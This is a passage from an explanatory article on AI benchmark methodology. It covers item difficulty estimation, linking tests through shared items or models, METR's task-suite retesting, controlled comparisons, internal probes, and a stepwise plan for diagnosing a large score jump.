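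A new model may also be better than every model used to estimate item difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* points out that the items none of those models solved all get the same maximum difficulty. The test therefore can't distinguish a small advance from a large one, just when capability may have jumped.

Even ordinary progress makes the estimates less accurate. When Li and colleagues set the difficulties using models released before May 2024, the average error on later models was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

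*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes testing models within the known range on a fixed set of items. For a model outside that range, the method generates new items near the limit of the model's ability and places them on the same scale. *Reliable and Efficient*, a Stanford project page, also proposes generating items, and it identifies estimating item difficulties and building a varied item bank as the main expenses of adaptive testing.

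### Linking tests through shared items

When researchers replace a test with a harder one, the two tests need something in common for their scores to be comparable. School examiners, for example, often repeat some questions from one year to the next. If this year's pupils do better on those questions, the examiners can attribute that part of the change in scores to the pupils rather than the test.

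Habba, Itzhak and colleagues applied this idea to AI benchmarks in *Growing Pains*. They chose "anchor" items from each benchmark and kept their estimated difficulties fixed when adding the next benchmark, because re-estimating everything would have shifted the scale and made old capability estimates incomparable with new ones. With 100 anchors per benchmark, they could predict a model's score on a full benchmark to within 2–3 points, without rerunning the older models.

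An error of that size is acceptable for a 20-point jump, but it would hide the gain of less than two points between years 3 and 4 in the opening example. The method also needs many models to estimate the difficulties. On one of the two benchmark collections that Habba and colleagues tried, the results were unstable with 25 models, and the predictions became reliable only with about 100.

The choice of anchors also matters, because a set of anchors can have coverage gaps like any other test. When the researchers picked the items with the highest discrimination, the errors were much larger because those items covered only a narrow part of the range.

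Habba and colleagues added their benchmarks in random order, whereas real benchmarks tend to get harder over time. A new benchmark that is far harder than all the old anchors would be a tougher case. Leaks are also a risk, because if models have memorized the anchors, they will look more capable than they are, and the new items will look harder than they are.

### Linking tests through shared models

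Two tests can also be linked by models scored on both, instead of by shared items, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses this method to put 733 model versions on one scale, with benchmarks from 2024 to 2026. One version of GPT-4o from May 2024 has results on 17 of the 40 benchmark versions, which helps link benchmarks across the whole period. The method assumes that a model's capability never changes, so it treats a product name as a new model whenever the developer updates the weights behind it.

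Tests can also change without notice. The study assumes that a benchmark has a new version if, among models scored at two consecutive dates, more than half have different scores and the median change is at least one point. Anyone who maintains a chart of published scores could use a similar rule to catch revisions.

An evaluator can choose the shared models deliberately. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, compares each new model with a fixed panel of 20 models. These were chosen from nearly 200 so that their win rates would be about five points apart, from 2% to 96%. Scores remain comparable after small corrections but not after a change of panel, and the version number shows which kind of change was made. A model that beats the whole panel nearly every time still reaches a ceiling.

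Adding more shared models makes the link between two benchmarks more precise, but it can't make their scores comparable if they measure different skills. Simulations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggest that linked scores can reveal a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months when noise is moderate. The method also gave many false alarms, so its developers recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

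### Retesting older models

METR's change of task suite in January 2026 shows why old models are worth keeping. METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR ran the new tasks on two models just before they went out of service.

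The time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% on the new suite, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These are the figures for GPT-5 and the GPT-4 version from November 2023:

| Task suite | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old for both | 8.5 minutes | 138 minutes | 16-fold |
| New for both | 3.6 minutes | 214 minutes | 59-fold |
| Old for GPT-4, new for GPT-5 | 8.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 25-fold |

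Without the retest, METR would have had only the last row, which mixes two scales. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models' horizons on the two suites. A doubling on the old suite corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If the suites had differed only by a constant factor, the increase would have been twofold.

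Seven models are too few to establish this difference precisely. In METR's published figures, the five newer models alone show an increase of about 2.04-fold for each doubling, so nearly all the extra growth comes from the two old versions of GPT-4. Costa estimates that evaluators would need about 23 to 31 shared models to detect a 10% distortion reliably, and recommends choosing models that cover the whole range of scores.

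Open-weight models are useful for such a panel because nobody can withdraw the copies that evaluators have saved. Costa recommends regularly retesting a fixed group of them. But weaker models can't show how a new test behaves at the level of the leading ones, so the panel also needs some closed models.

### Changing one condition at a time

METR changed its testing software and its tasks at the same time, so either could have altered the results. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. METR then ran three models on the new tasks with both, and the horizons were almost identical. For o3, they were 116 and 119 minutes. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the overall change.

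The same approach can show whether a higher score comes from a better model or better elicitation. An evaluator first gives both models the same prompts, tools, computing budget and marking procedure, then changes one of these at a time. Costa adds that the marker also needs to stay the same, since a different language model judge can give identical answers different scores.

Tests need more than one compute budget because models differ in what they can do with more computing power. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' gains at large budgets came mainly from solving additional problems and solving them more reliably. The newer models didn't consistently use fewer tokens. A test with a small budget could therefore hide much of the difference between two generations of models.

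Identical conditions can also be unfair. Software designed for an older model may hold back a newer one, as the standard harness apparently did with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Testing each model in several setups helps, but the number of runs multiplies quickly. Testing two models at three budgets in two harnesses requires 12 runs of the whole test.

### Measures inside the network

When a network's answers show no progress, researchers can examine its weights or internal activity. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, recommend combining continuous scores, which show whether the marking rule created a threshold, with internal measures, which show when the network began to compute its answers differently. They also recommend comparing several model sizes and random seeds, with the same prompts.

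In the parity experiment described earlier, the network's weights changed before its score did. Detecting such changes requires access to the weights and, ideally, to many copies saved during training. Researchers also need to know what to look for. They knew which digits mattered in the parity task, but nobody knows the equivalent for a task like running a research project. Internal measures are therefore better for explaining a past jump in score than for predicting the next one.

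Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some piece of information from a network's activity. Probes can mislead because they may succeed even if the network never uses that information. A stronger test is to change the suspected mechanism and see whether the network's answers change. Baherwani and colleagues did this by transplanting attention patterns into an earlier copy of a model.

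### What each remedy is for

This table includes the remedies from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit or another continuous score | All-or-nothing scoring | Checkpoints, or access to probabilities | Rewards easy steps or irrelevant skills |
| Repeated attempts | Scores near zero | Often thousands of runs | Lucky guesses and marking errors |
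| New or rewritten items | Coverage gaps | Writing and checking items | The new items may need a different skill |
| Results for each item | Gaps and clusters of similar items | Little, if evaluators keep records | Noise, with few models or attempts |
| Adaptive testing | Too few items near a model's level | A large bank with known difficulties | Gaps in the bank, or a model beyond its range |
| Shared items | A change of test | Often about 100 models to set difficulties | Leaked or unsuitable anchors |
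| Shared models and retesting | A change of test | Rerunning old models | Withdrawn models, or too few in common |
| Changing one condition at a time | Poor elicitation | A run for each combination | Misses setups that nobody tried |
| Credit above a reference solution | The ceiling of pass/fail marking | Tasks with measurable quality | Noise and cheating |
| Judging transcripts | Saturation | A calibrated judge and visible reasoning | New types of model |
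| Internal measures | Changes that don't show in the answers | Access to weights and saved copies | Information the network doesn't use |
| Publishing the score with the pass/fail result | Pass marks | Almost nothing | The score may have thresholds of its own |

Most of these remedies each fix only one problem. Partial credit on the old items won't fill a gap in difficulty between them, and new items won't reveal progress if the evaluator marks long tasks all or nothing.

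### A plan for a 20-point jump

Suppose an older model scores 40% on a 200-item test and its successor scores 60%. The evaluator can start with the checks that need the fewest resources.

1. **Compare the models item by item.** Suppose the new model solves 50 items that the old one failed, and fails 10 that the old one solved. Luck would almost never produce such a lopsided split. Next, group the 50 by topic. Many benchmarks contain sets of similar items, and METR's roughly 230 tasks come from only about 80 families, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If 30 of the 50 gains are in one family, the model may have learned one new skill or seen leaked material.

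2. **Test both models in both setups.** Suppose the published scores came from different software. If the old model gets 52% with the new software and the new model gets 50% with the old software, the better model accounts for 8–10 points of the jump and the better software for 10–12. This takes 400 more runs, one for each item in each missing combination.

3. **Try fresh questions.** Write questions of the same kind and similar difficulty that neither model could have seen. If the old model still scores about 40% but the new one drops from 60% to 45%, recall probably explains most of the jump. If both scores drop, the fresh questions may simply be harder.

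4. **Look for progress within tasks.** If each task has 20 steps and mistakes are independent, a rise from 40% to 60% requires accuracy per step to go from only 95.5% to 97.5%. Checkpoints or a step-by-step record can show whether the improvement was that small. This step doesn't apply to one-word answers.

5. **Convert the score into capability.** If all the items are equally hard, the jump from 40% to 60% represents a gain of 0.8 units on the item response curve. On the evenly spaced test from the opening example, it represents 2.2 units. The evaluator needs estimates of the items' difficulty to know which figure is closer.

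6. **Add items and bring back earlier models.** Write about 30 items to cover the largest gaps and the range between the two models. Then give them to both models and three of their predecessors, under the same conditions. With eight attempts at each item, this takes 1,200 runs. If the predecessors improved steadily on the new items, the old test hid gradual progress. If they were level with one another and only the newest model does much better, a real leap is more likely.

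The evaluator can stop early if the first few checks explain nearly all of the jump in score. If a leap in capability still seems likely after the sixth step, and the model's weights are available, internal measures may help explain it. The report should give both scores, the estimated capability gain with its margin of error, and any explanations the evaluator couldn't test.
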